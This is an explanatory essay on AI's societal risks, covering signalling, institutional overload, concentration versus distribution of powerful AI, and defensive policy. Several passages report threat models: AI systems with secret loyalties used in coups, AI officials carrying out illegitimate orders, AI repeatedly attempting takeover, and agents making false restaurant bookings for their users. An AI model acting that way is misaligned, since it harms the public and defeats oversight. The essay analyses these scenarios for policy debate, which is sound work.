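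MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless expect AI to improve human reasoning overall. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, an effect that lasted about two months. Part of their worry is that AI could disrupt public debate before anyone learns to use it to repair the damage.

### When effort no longer limits what arrives

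AI can also overwhelm institutions without an explosion in technology. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, argue that many institutions relied on the difficulty of writing to limit how much people sent them. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many people were sending it AI-written stories. Schneier and Sanders see the same problem in courts, newspapers, academic journals and lawmakers' offices.

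A planning office that receives 200 objections a month and spends 30 minutes reading each one needs 100 hours, which it can manage if it has 120 hours of staff time. If AI made objections so easy to write that ten times as many arrived, the office would need 1,000 hours and fall 880 hours further behind every month. It could read all 2,000 objections in the original 100 hours only by spending three minutes on each, including those that raise a serious problem.

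Very long submissions, apparently written by AI, delayed wind farm planning in Põhja-Pärnumaa, a municipality in Estonia, according to ERR News's *Courts, local government being inundated with sometimes comedic AI-generated submissions*. The municipality had to answer residents' opinions before it could proceed, and its head said that other work stopped. Public bodies often can't turn such material away. In Britain, the information regulator says that a request for official information still counts if AI drafted it, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026).

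However, the old limit also kept out people with good reasons to write. Schneier and Sanders point out that the rich could always pay someone to write persuasively for them, and that scientists who were not native English speakers often had to pay for help with their papers. Some of the extra objections may come from residents with real concerns who previously lacked the time or confidence to object.

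### When effort no longer sorts good from bad

Readers can also learn something about a sender from the effort behind a message. Suppose a carefully written letter to an employer is worth 3 to any job applicant, because it improves their chance of being hired. On the same scale, the time and trouble of writing it come to 1 for a good applicant and 4 for a weak one. Good applicants gain 2 by writing, while weak ones would lose 1, so only good applicants write. If 20 of 100 applicants are good, the employer receives 20 letters and knows whom to interview.

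With AI, writing the letter takes almost no effort for anyone. All 100 applicants send one, and only one letter in five comes from a good applicant, so choosing among the letter writers is no better than choosing at random. A smaller drop in effort would have the same effect. If the effort falls to 0.5 for good applicants and 2 for weak ones, writing is still four times easier for the good applicants, but weak applicants now gain 1 overall by writing, so they write too. Once employers notice, they stop rewarding letters, and good applicants can no longer stand out by writing one.

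The economist Michael Spence described this kind of signalling in 1973. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for it on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for coding jobs. Before language models became common, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply.

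Galdin and Silbert then used data from the earlier period to simulate a market in which employers could learn nothing from proposals. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often, and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Employers were no worse off on average, because they paid lower wages. The total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1 per cent. Most of the harm fell on able workers, who tended to charge more and could no longer show that they were worth it.

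The simulation removes the signal completely, which may exaggerate the loss. Experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, cited in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), found that screening became 4 to 9 per cent less accurate when applicants could use ChatGPT. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but mostly in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. The improved letters did not lead to more interviews.

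An employer who distrusts cover letters can rely on qualifications and work history instead. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, show mathematically that the more applicants with similar records differ in how easily they can manipulate what they submit, the closer the best hiring rule comes to using only the record. But newcomers have little record to show, and on Freelancer.com, reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in Galdin and Silbert's estimates of workers' ability.

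Applicants can still signal their ability if they can do more than send or withhold a letter. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) models workers who choose how much output to produce, using any mix of their own effort and AI. In this model, employers can still tell more able workers from less able ones, but the most able have to work harder to stay ahead.

### Visible crises and slow erosion

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, uses the term "policy myopia" for the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slow structural risks. Sahoo expects AI to make this worse by selecting whatever information attracts the most attention, which leads governments to devote their money and analysts to emergencies. Experts in prevention then leave because crises keep interrupting their work, so governments become worse at preventing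 crises and hand more decisions to AI.

In Sahoo's simulation, institutions lose the ability to recover after 15 to 20 years. That estimate deserves little weight because it depends on assumed rates of decline. For example, the simulation assumes that if officials delegate every decision and never practise making them, their capacity falls by 17 per cent a year, which halves it in under four years. Capacity can never rise in the model's main equation, so the model cannot test whether institutions could rebuild it.

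The basic concern does not depend on the simulation. MacAskill and Moorhouse also fear that if each advance in AI is modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening. They suggest choosing a warning point in advance, such as when AI does half the work of machine learning research.

A visible crisis can make governments act quickly. In one fictional story in Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, governments leave a powerful open-weight model unrestricted until criminals use it for a wave of cyberattacks. The United States, the European Union and China then pass matching bans within months, but by then nobody can recall the copies already online. The story suggests why gradual disempowerment would be harder to deal with, since it might never produce an emergency that forces governments to act.

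### Can institutions use the same tools?

One argument against this view is that institutions can use AI too. If software helped the planning office deal with an objection in three minutes instead of 30, the office could handle 2,000 in the original 100 hours. Courts already use AI to sort cases, and employers use it to review applications. The chair of Riga city council's development committee wants the law to let officials use AI tools to answer AI-written letters, according to Jauns.lv's *Rīgas dome ceļ trauksmi par pārslodzi, ko rada mākslīgā intelekta draudi*.

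In *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (2026), Schneier and Sanders reply that this starts an arms race, in which each side keeps using more of the same technology to gain an edge. They expect any advantage to be temporary. Brazil's courts began using AI to sort cases and then received more cases filed with AI's help. If the planning office's new speed encouraged people to send 20,000 objections, the office would need 1,000 hours again.

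Officials are also at a disadvantage because they remain responsible for what they send. A resident can submit a text without reading it, but Estonian prosecutors, for example, insist that a person review and sign every response. Checking 20,000 replies at five minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours, however fast the software drafts them. Thomas reported in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* that the leader of Newport City Council in Wales sees great potential in AI for simple enquiries but does not want the council's AI answering letters written by AI.

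How far the arms race goes probably depends on what people gain from sending more messages. Someone whose bins were not collected has little reason to complain a hundred times, but a company faking public support or an opponent trying to delay a project has reason to send messages in bulk. In 2017, broadband companies arranged for millions of fraudulent comments to reach the US Federal Communications Commission, and a 19-year-old student sent millions supporting the other side. Both used software that was primitive compared with today's AI.

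Institutions can instead bring back the effort that sending a submission used to take. In March 2026 the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants moved its session exams back to test centres wherever it could, because of concerns about the security of remote exams. The Riga official also wants to limit the length of submissions and the number of attachments. An employer could set a supervised task that weak applicants would find much harder than strong applicants would. These measures could restore the old filter, but supervision costs money, and a length limit may exclude a resident whose case really is complicated.

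Help from AI may come too late for the larger decisions that concern MacAskill and Moorhouse. They agree that some problems, such as the search for new drugs, can wait for better AI. But somebody could use a moderately advanced system to seize a government before more capable systems were available to help prevent it. Officials may also be slow to use the help that exists. In 2025, civil servants working on sensitive matters in the United States and Britain could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public.

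Some agreements are possible only before anyone knows who will have the most powerful AI, because the winner will no longer have a reason to share. Before then, a country with a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent share, and its rival might accept a similar bargain.

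## The view that powerful AI should be in few hands

Faster institutions would help little if one person could kill millions before anyone noticed. Some writers expect AI to give ordinary people access to weapons that could do this, and conclude that the number of actors with powerful AI is itself a danger. They want to keep the most dangerous systems in few hands, though they disagree about how few.

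### Why numbers matter

Suppose each actor with a powerful AI system has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, through malice or by mistake. If the actors' risks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* actors causes a catastrophe in a given year is 1 − 0.99^*n*. That is about 10 per cent for ten actors and 63 per cent for a hundred. For ten actors, the chance also reaches 63 per cent over ten years.

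The result depends heavily on the assumption that the actors fail independently. If all hundred used the same model and could only fail together, the yearly risk would stay at 1 per cent, though the failure might be much larger. The calculation also treats every actor as equally capable. If only ten had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the other ninety had a 0.01 per cent chance each, the total would be about 10 per cent. The calculation also leaves out defence. If vaccines, police and security software stopped nine catastrophes in ten, a hundred actors would be about as dangerous as ten without those defences.

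The risk that each actor poses may also depend on how many others there are. A sole owner of powerful AI might be more careful because it has no rival to beat, or more reckless because nobody can stop it. If a monopoly's yearly risk rose to 10 per cent, it would be no safer than the ten actors it replaced.

### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck, and that a technology can't be uninvented once it has been drawn.

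Bostrom's main example is a world with "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines a world where passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass is enough to cause a nuclear explosion. A government could close every physics department, but the excluded students would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some.

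If everyone could use AI powerful enough to cause mass destruction, a tiny minority could destroy civilisation. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would cause such destruction even if they suffered greatly for it, and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million. At one in a million, there would be 8,000 of them in a world of eight billion people. If only 1,000 specialists could use the technology, and they were no more likely than anyone else to belong to this group, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 0.1 per cent.

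Modest restrictions would achieve much less. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker, a thousand or a million, and he treats the threshold as roughly equally likely to fall within each tenfold step. Halving the number of potential attackers covers only 0.3 of a step, which is 10 per cent of a range of three steps and 5 per cent of a range of six. The same reasoning applies to halving the number of people with access.

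Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

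Some of what Nick Bostrom calls "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, would be dangerous even in a few hands. In his "safe first strike" scenario, nuclear powers could destroy their rivals' weapons by attacking first, so fear alone might start a war. Keeping the weapons from terrorists would not help, because the danger comes from the governments that already have them. In another scenario, very many people each do slight damage for an ordinary reason such as money, as with greenhouse gas emissions.

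Bostrom considers two remedies. One is policing effective enough to stop almost anyone who prepares an act of mass destruction. He imagines everybody wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI monitors the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious activity. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The other is global governance strong enough to settle disputes between great powers and make every state police its own territory. A singleton could provide both. Bostrom doubts that governments could safely wait for a black ball to appear, because such a system would take years to build and they might have only days of warning.

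### The most optimistic actor decides

Larger numbers of actors can be dangerous even if everyone means well. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects all the others. If each member acts on their own judgement of the common good, the action will happen more often than it should, because one member who overestimates its benefits is enough to make it happen.

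Suppose several laboratories each have a model that would do more harm than good if they published its weights (the trained parameters). Each laboratory studies the question honestly and independently, and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. If one publishes, the others can't undo it. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one publishes is 41 per cent, and with twenty it is 88 per cent.

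Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains the problem using the "winner's curse" in auctions. The winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. A laboratory that finds it is the only one wanting to publish has similar reason to doubt its judgment.

The published version of the argument, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), proposes a principle that would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. Following it need not mean having fewer laboratories. If three of the five had to agree before any could publish, and their errors were independent, the chance of a wrong publication would fall from 41 per cent to about 1 per cent. But requiring all five to agree would let the most pessimistic laboratory decide. If publication were beneficial and each laboratory had a 10 per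 cent chance of failing to see this, at least one would block it 41 per cent of the time.

As the critical post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out, Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their principle. People who act without society's consent include reformers and inventors as well as the reckless. However, humanity survived its past mistakes, so they are weak evidence about a technology whose first misuse could be irreversible.

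### How few is few?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply the argument to AI. They cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They argue that a similar group could do far more damage if AI guided it through designing and spreading a pathogen.

People who hold this view accept that everyone should have a technology that mainly helps defenders. But they think attackers have the advantage in biology, where a virus can spread before anyone develops a cure, and against power and water systems, whose operators may leave software flaws unfixed for years. The strength of their case depends largely on how well the evidence supports this.

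The mildest restrictions Hendrycks and colleagues propose apply to customers. A company could train its model to refuse dangerous virology requests, and lift the restriction for researchers whose identity and work it has checked. Everyone else could still use the model for other purposes. Anyone who obtains the weights can remove these safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want companies to protect weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, and want countries to agree never to release the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist.

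They also want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still at the location the buyer had declared. A chip could also estimate its position from signal delays, accurately enough to identify the country it was in, and switch itself off if someone had smuggled it abroad.

None of this would leave only one actor with powerful AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call their plan the "Multipolar Strategy", and think that keeping secrets from rival superpowers is implausible because American AI companies would have to exclude their many Chinese researchers and lose much of their talent. The plan instead distinguishes states, which can deter one another, from terrorists, who are much harder to deter.

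Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a threat between states that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly spoiling the model's training and, as a last resort, by bombing the data centre. *Against racing to AGI* objects that if projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, with a risk of nuclear escalation. To make escalation less likely, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on rules, including not fortifying their data centres.

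A single national project would concentrate AI much further. A US congressional commission has proposed one modeled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the idea because China could see the site by satellite and would probably attack or sabotage it before it succeeded. An international project, which they compare to the physics laboratory CERN, might look less threatening, but they note that it has attracted less interest from policymakers. Bostrom's global authority would concentrate AI even more, since it could forbid states to run their own projects.

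Customer checks and secured weights could reduce the number of people able to build a biological weapon from millions to thousands, but they would not stop governments from competing. If two governments each run an independent 10 per cent risk of losing control of a superintelligence, the chance that at least one does is 19 per cent, however well they guard their models from terrorists. Only deterrence, an agreement or a common authority would reduce the risk from this competition.

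### The danger of a seizure of power

Restricting AI to a few people gives those people an advantage over everyone else. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how they could use it to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse to take part, with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the army and government later adopt. A small group with sole access to the most capable models could use them to plan a coup and overcome resistance.

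Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes a less dramatic route in his essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). A government could order AI tax officials to pursue its political opponents, and the systems would not leak the order or resign over it. The executive has adopted AI faster than legislatures and courts, which may be unable to keep up with its actions.

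A global authority would have the same weakness on a larger scale. Bostrom acknowledges that it would create a single point of failure, which an interest group or the followers of a harmful ideology might capture. The surveillance meant to catch terrorists would also expose dissidents. Such a regime might last indefinitely, making it a catastrophe as irreversible as the one it was supposed to prevent.

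In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom replies that central control need not mean uniformity. A singleton could enforce a few rules and deliberately preserve different societies within it. Countries that created one in advance could share its benefits more fairly than a state that had already won a race would. This argument describes a good singleton but does not explain how to keep it from turning bad.

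Restricting only dangerous uses of AI is easier to defend than restricting access to the most powerful models altogether. Journalists and judges do not need help designing viruses to hold a government to account, so a company could refuse that help to almost everyone and still give journalists and judges its best model for other work. Dangerous and legitimate uses are harder to separate in hacking, because the skills needed to find a flaw in a power station's software also help its owner repair it.

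Bostrom also argues that people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He may be right, but they would have to decide before knowing whether a weapon that destructive was possible. If none ever appeared, they would have risked tyranny for nothing. Bostrom does not say whether, overall, the protection is worth the danger.

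### When a safeguard makes another danger worse

Barak describes a choice between controlling AI and distributing it. Someone who fears terrorism would restrict models and research to trusted people, while someone who fears tyranny would want citizens, journalists and oversight bodies to have strong AI too. Barak thinks neither extreme would end well.

In his scenario, people blame AI for heavy job losses, and public opposition slows the construction of data centres. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and stops the general release of new models, restricting them to national security and the laboratories' own research. Rumours spread about what these hidden systems can do. China stops publishing its models and begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes that it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted to strike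 first.

In Bostrom's terms, the restriction reduces the danger from individuals and increases the danger from states. Barak offers the story as a rough outline, without a probability. The US government could also avoid some of the steps in the story, for example by letting foreign inspectors into the laboratories while keeping the models from the public. But the story shows that the number of people with access is a poor measure of safety if those who still have it become more afraid of one another.

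Barak would keep restrictions narrow, aim them at measurable risks and continue to release advanced models widely with close monitoring. A North Korean intelligence officer might try an American model if the worst outcome was a refusal, but would be more reluctant if the attempt could expose the whole plan. Barak also argues that a system reliable enough for national security or for training its own successor should be reliable enough to release with good safeguards. He concedes that a billion users can attack a model in ways that a closed group can't, but thinks failures in a closed group are more likely to go unnoticed.

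Monitoring works only while the company runs the model on its own computers. Barak expects openly published models to keep improving, and doubts that companies can always block access to dangerous biological information. He therefore sees restrictions on such information as a way to gain time to improve virus detection, develop vaccines faster and check orders for synthetic DNA.

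## The view that many hands are safer and society can adapt

Some writers would let AI spread and put most of the effort into better defences, rather than restrict AI to gain time to build them. They give two independent reasons. One is that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to manage it. The other is that a world with many powerful actors is worth building even if change comes fast, because the actors can check one another and AI could help them cooperate.

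### Why AI might spread slowly

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as "normal". They mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that institutions will influence its effects as they did with earlier inventions.

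A technology goes through several stages before it changes how people live. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. In a presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan gave the example of language models. Companies built them into code editors, which let individuals make simple apps. A breakthrough in methods speeds up only the first stage. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the century of inventions that MacAskill and Moorhouse fit into a decade would take much longer to reach most people.

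The productivity gains from electrifying factories took nearly 40 years to show up in the statistics after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Owners saw little benefit until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also required different ways of hiring, training and supervising workers. Each industry had to experiment to find out what worked.

Where mistakes are dangerous, caution slows adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or circumstances, such as the risk that someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. The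 tool based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness.

Safety also limits how fast AI can learn from experience. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but the process took over two decades because developers could only gradually expose the public to cars that might crash. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

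Electricity may be a poor guide if AI can do some of the reorganising itself, because a system that could study a company and redesign its work would shorten the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulation would be harder if people adopted AI for important tasks too quickly for officials to intervene in time. They had seen no examples of this by 2025, and want governments to watch the rate of adoption closely. They have kept to their view since then. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from June 2026 arguing that AI will not replace software engineers and one from August on why AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

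They also think people will stay in control, because an organisation gives a system important decisions only after it has handled minor ones well. A robot that stole paperclips when sent to buy some would never get a more responsible job. This is a good reason to expect companies to reject unreliable systems. It is less reassuring about Critch's Production Web, where companies remove their human managers because the management software performs well at every step.

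Narayanan and Kapoor also see no clear reason for countries to race to the bottom on the safety of ordinary AI products, since most accidents would harm the country that allowed them. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, whose dangers provoked opposition at home. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of this argument, and they concede that competition made social media worse, as TikTok pushed its rivals to fill their feeds with recommended posts. People can blame the manufacturer when a car's brakes fail, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media has done, and regulators have been slow to act.

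### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policies limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls, licences or a ban on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which is society's capacity to limit the harm from a shock and keep functioning.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be selling shoes or stealing passwords, and the text could be much the same. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest customers. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training stop many fraudulent messages, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor would strengthen those defences, and would screen purchases of dangerous materials to try to stop biological attacks.

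Restrictions can also fail suddenly. Suppose two countries each face 100 criminal groups, and each group would use the same AI model to attack a hospital. Country A keeps the model from 90 of its groups, and its hospitals stop half of the attacks by the other ten, so five succeed. Country B restricts nothing, but its hospitals stop 95 per cent of attacks, so five succeed there too. If somebody leaks the model, 50 attacks succeed in country A and still only five in country B.

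The example assumes that defences as good as country B's are possible. They may not be possible against a contagious virus, where one successful attack might cause a catastrophe. A country can also restrict access and improve its defences at the same time.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that governments would need ever stricter controls to achieve the same effect, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They add that with fewer suppliers, more products would depend on the same model and be more likely to fail at the same time, much as computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. They also expect that fewer independent researchers would be able to study the best models for flaws.

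Many of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as early warning systems, accident reporting and whistleblower protection, would help whatever AI turns out to be like. Others are a gamble. Releasing open-weight models would spread power more evenly if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They suggest that governments cautiously promote such releases and prepare to change course, though doing so would not affect models already published.

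Critics think the comparison with earlier technologies is too comforting. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and calls for urgent work on governance and alignment in case superintelligent AI arrives.

### The reply to new dangers in 2026

The journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI was affecting the job market slowly, but thought its dangers could justify extraordinary measures, including bans on selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They said their argument about slow adoption was never meant to cover attackers, who can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to change how it works. Whether misuse is manageable depends instead on who gains more from a new capability, attackers or defenders, and on how well society prepares.

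Countries could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, with great effort, because the weapons require enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the public gets access to a new capability at most a few months after it appears in a frontier model. They accept that even a short delay can be useful, since testing models before release, for example, could give defenders time to prepare. But a few months' delay achieves little unless hospitals and power companies use the time to prepare.

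Kapoor and Narayanan take some encouragement from the history of computer security. Fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs to expose its faults, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, including criminals, but software makers used them to repair their own products, which they knew better than outsiders did. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that when computer worms and similar attacks were new, 15-year-olds could shut down major shopping sites and search engines.

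They expect the adjustment to AI to be rough too, especially for schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies. In their view, Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants are important but far from sufficient. They want public money to pay for AI-assisted security tests at institutions that can't afford their own, and to reward experts who report flaws.

Their position on biological weapons became a little more cautious. In 2025 they wrote that terrorists' use of AI would not make bioterrorism an AI risk, just as the information already online does not make it an internet risk. In 2026 they acknowledged that AI may lower some barriers to information, though an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. If AI systems can teach more of that skill, society will have to rely more on controlling materials and equipment.

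Resilience is also harder to organise than restriction. A president can order a few companies to hold back a model, while better defences require legislators to fund them and many agencies and local bodies to work together. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this, and think its weakness explains why drastic action looks attractive. Their remedy therefore depends on institutions that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect to fall behind. Slow adoption would give those institutions time to deal with changes in employment, but it would not slow an attacker.

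### Building a world of many actors

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes seriously the possibility that superintelligence will arrive within about five years, but he still wants power to be widely distributed. In *d/acc* (2025) he proposes that people speed up technologies that protect more than they harm and don't require a central authority. The "d" stands for "defensive", "decentralized", "democratic" and "differential", and "acc" for "acceleration".

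He imagines a dangerous virus appearing in 2042. People carry devices that can detect it in the air, most buildings filter their air, and hospitals anywhere can make a vaccine from published instructions. The outbreak ends within two months although many people ignore the advice, and nobody has to watch every laboratory or force everyone to comply. To use invented numbers, if each patient would normally infect 2.5 others and filters halve that, the figure falls to 1.25. If masks and staying at home prevent 30 per cent of the remaining infections, it falls below 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks.

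Buterin argues that defence and decentralisation depend on each other. Where attack is easy, people either live in constant danger or accept a strong protector who may never give up power. He therefore criticises people who want to decentralise AI without improving defences. He also distrusts central control in the name of safety, since the centre can make serious mistakes. The World Health Organization, for instance, took years to acknowledge that COVID spreads through the air. He thinks stopping progress altogether would be harmful, and also unstable because whoever cheated would get ahead.

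The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that if superintelligence is only a few years away, there may be no time to build these defences, so someone must also slow the dangerous work. One of his two proposals in response is legal liability, mainly for people who use AI, but also for the companies that develop it or offer it to customers, because many users could not pay for a disaster. He would also consider holding owners liable if an AI system hacked their computers and used them to cause a catastrophe. That would give a power company a strong reason to fix its security, but a small hospital might be unable to pay for either the repairs or the damage. Liability would also do little to restrain armies, which he considers the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe.

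If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could contain a component that shuts them down unless three international bodies each renew their permission every week. The same permission would cover all the chips, so the bodies could not secretly favour one country. But any one of them could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. So although he defends decentralisation, he would give very few bodies emergency power over AI. They could use it only to stop AI, and it would give them no AI of their own.

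Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, which funds research on decentralised AI, makes a more tentative case in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. She concedes that a multipolar world has serious risks. Many groups could obtain the means to launch devastating biological or cyber attacks, AI systems might repeatedly try to take over, and societies could remain stuck in collective action problems. A political argument for unipolar control is that the United States could use its current lead to secure liberal values worldwide, and might lose that chance if China caught up.

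Duettmann shares the fears that a single authority could impose its values permanently or provoke rivals into attacking first. She adds that ruthless people would compete to run it, and that it would have fewer people looking for flaws in its AI than a varied group of companies and researchers would. She also notes that concentrated power has historically gone together with repression, though that record is weak evidence about what would happen if thousands of groups could make a pandemic virus. She argues that people should examine more carefully the possibility that a multipolar world would be safer, but doesn't claim to have shown that it would be.

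Part of Duettmann's answer to the risks is to build systems from isolated parts, so that an attacker who takes over one does not automatically control the rest. A small operating system called seL4 does this by letting each program reach only the memory and functions it has permission to use, and its designers have proved mathematically that the separation holds. Duettmann would apply the same principle to AI by using many specialised tools instead of one general agent. This helps with break-ins, but companies using very secure software could still race each other. To address that, she looks to AI that makes cooperation easier.

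### How AI could make agreements cheaper

People miss many useful agreements because it takes too much time and money to find a partner, negotiate terms and make sure everyone keeps to them. Economists call these transaction costs. Duettmann suggests that personal AI agents could search for deals and negotiate them on their owners' behalf.

Suppose a workshop's fan disturbs 20 households. Each would pay up to $60 for quiet, or $1,200 in total, and a quieter fan costs $700. Everyone could gain, but negotiating takes time worth $30 to each household and to the owner. An AI agent could do the same work for $2.

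| | People negotiate | AI agents negotiate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Value of quiet to the households | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Cost of the new fan | $700 | $700 |
| Cost of negotiating for all 21 parties | $630 | $42 |
| Net gain | −$130 | $458 |

With the agents, each household might pay the owner $45. Each household would then be $13 better off after paying for its agent, and the owner would make $198. Nobody had to order the workshop to change its fan. The only difference from before is that reaching an agreement costs less, since the fan and the households' wish for quiet are the same.

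The deal requires a lot of trust. Each agent must serve its own household, not a company that sells fans, and the owner must install the new fan and keep using it. If checking all of this cost $500, the agreement would again cost more than it was worth. If each household is asked for $45, the owner still makes a profit when four refuse to pay, but loses money when five do. A household may therefore pretend not to mind the noise and let its neighbours pay. A contract that takes effect only if all 20 sign would prevent this, but then any one of them could hold out for a better price.

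The neighbours also need to know whether the workshop has a legal right to make noise, since that decides who pays whom. The deal may also harm people outside it, for instance if the new fan blows fumes into the next street. Easier bargaining could also help people reach some harmful agreements, such as a secret deal between companies to raise prices.

AI might also make promises easier to believe. Duettmann describes work by Critch and others on programs that can read each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B, a simple promise of caution from B made no difference. But if B hands its decision to a program that will be cautious only if A's program is cautious too, A can no longer exploit B. A gets 3 if its program is cautious and 1 if its program races, so caution is the better choice. This works only if the published program really makes the decision, and a developer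 or government that runs another project in secret can still cheat.

Better forecasts could help people agree earlier that a problem is coming. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, often do better than individual experts, but few people have time to study thousands of questions and keep updating their answers. AI systems could do this, and the forecasting site Metaculus already runs a competition for them. Such forecasts might have shown the law firms in the opening example that senior lawyers would become scarce, but each firm would still have needed a reason to keep training people.

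Software can also mediate disputes by looking for points on which opponents agree. Buterin mentions two existing tools that don't depend on advanced AI. Pol.is lets people vote on one another's short statements and shows which ones appeal to groups that otherwise disagree. Community Notes, on the social network X, adds a correction to a post when users with differing views find the correction helpful. AI could help more people take part, for example by translating or summarising what they say. But a mediator that leaves out awkward opinions may produce an agreement that collapses once people notice the omission. Duettmann offers her own proposals as prototypes for her institute to fund, so it is still unknown how well they would work between serious rivals.

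### Why cooperation may need deliberate design

Giving everyone a capable and loyal agent could still produce a bad result. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine three AI systems that reserve restaurant tables in San Francisco. Each makes false bookings to secure more choices for its users. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing software counts the false bookings as real demand. Fully booked restaurants end the evening with empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though every system has done what its owner wanted.

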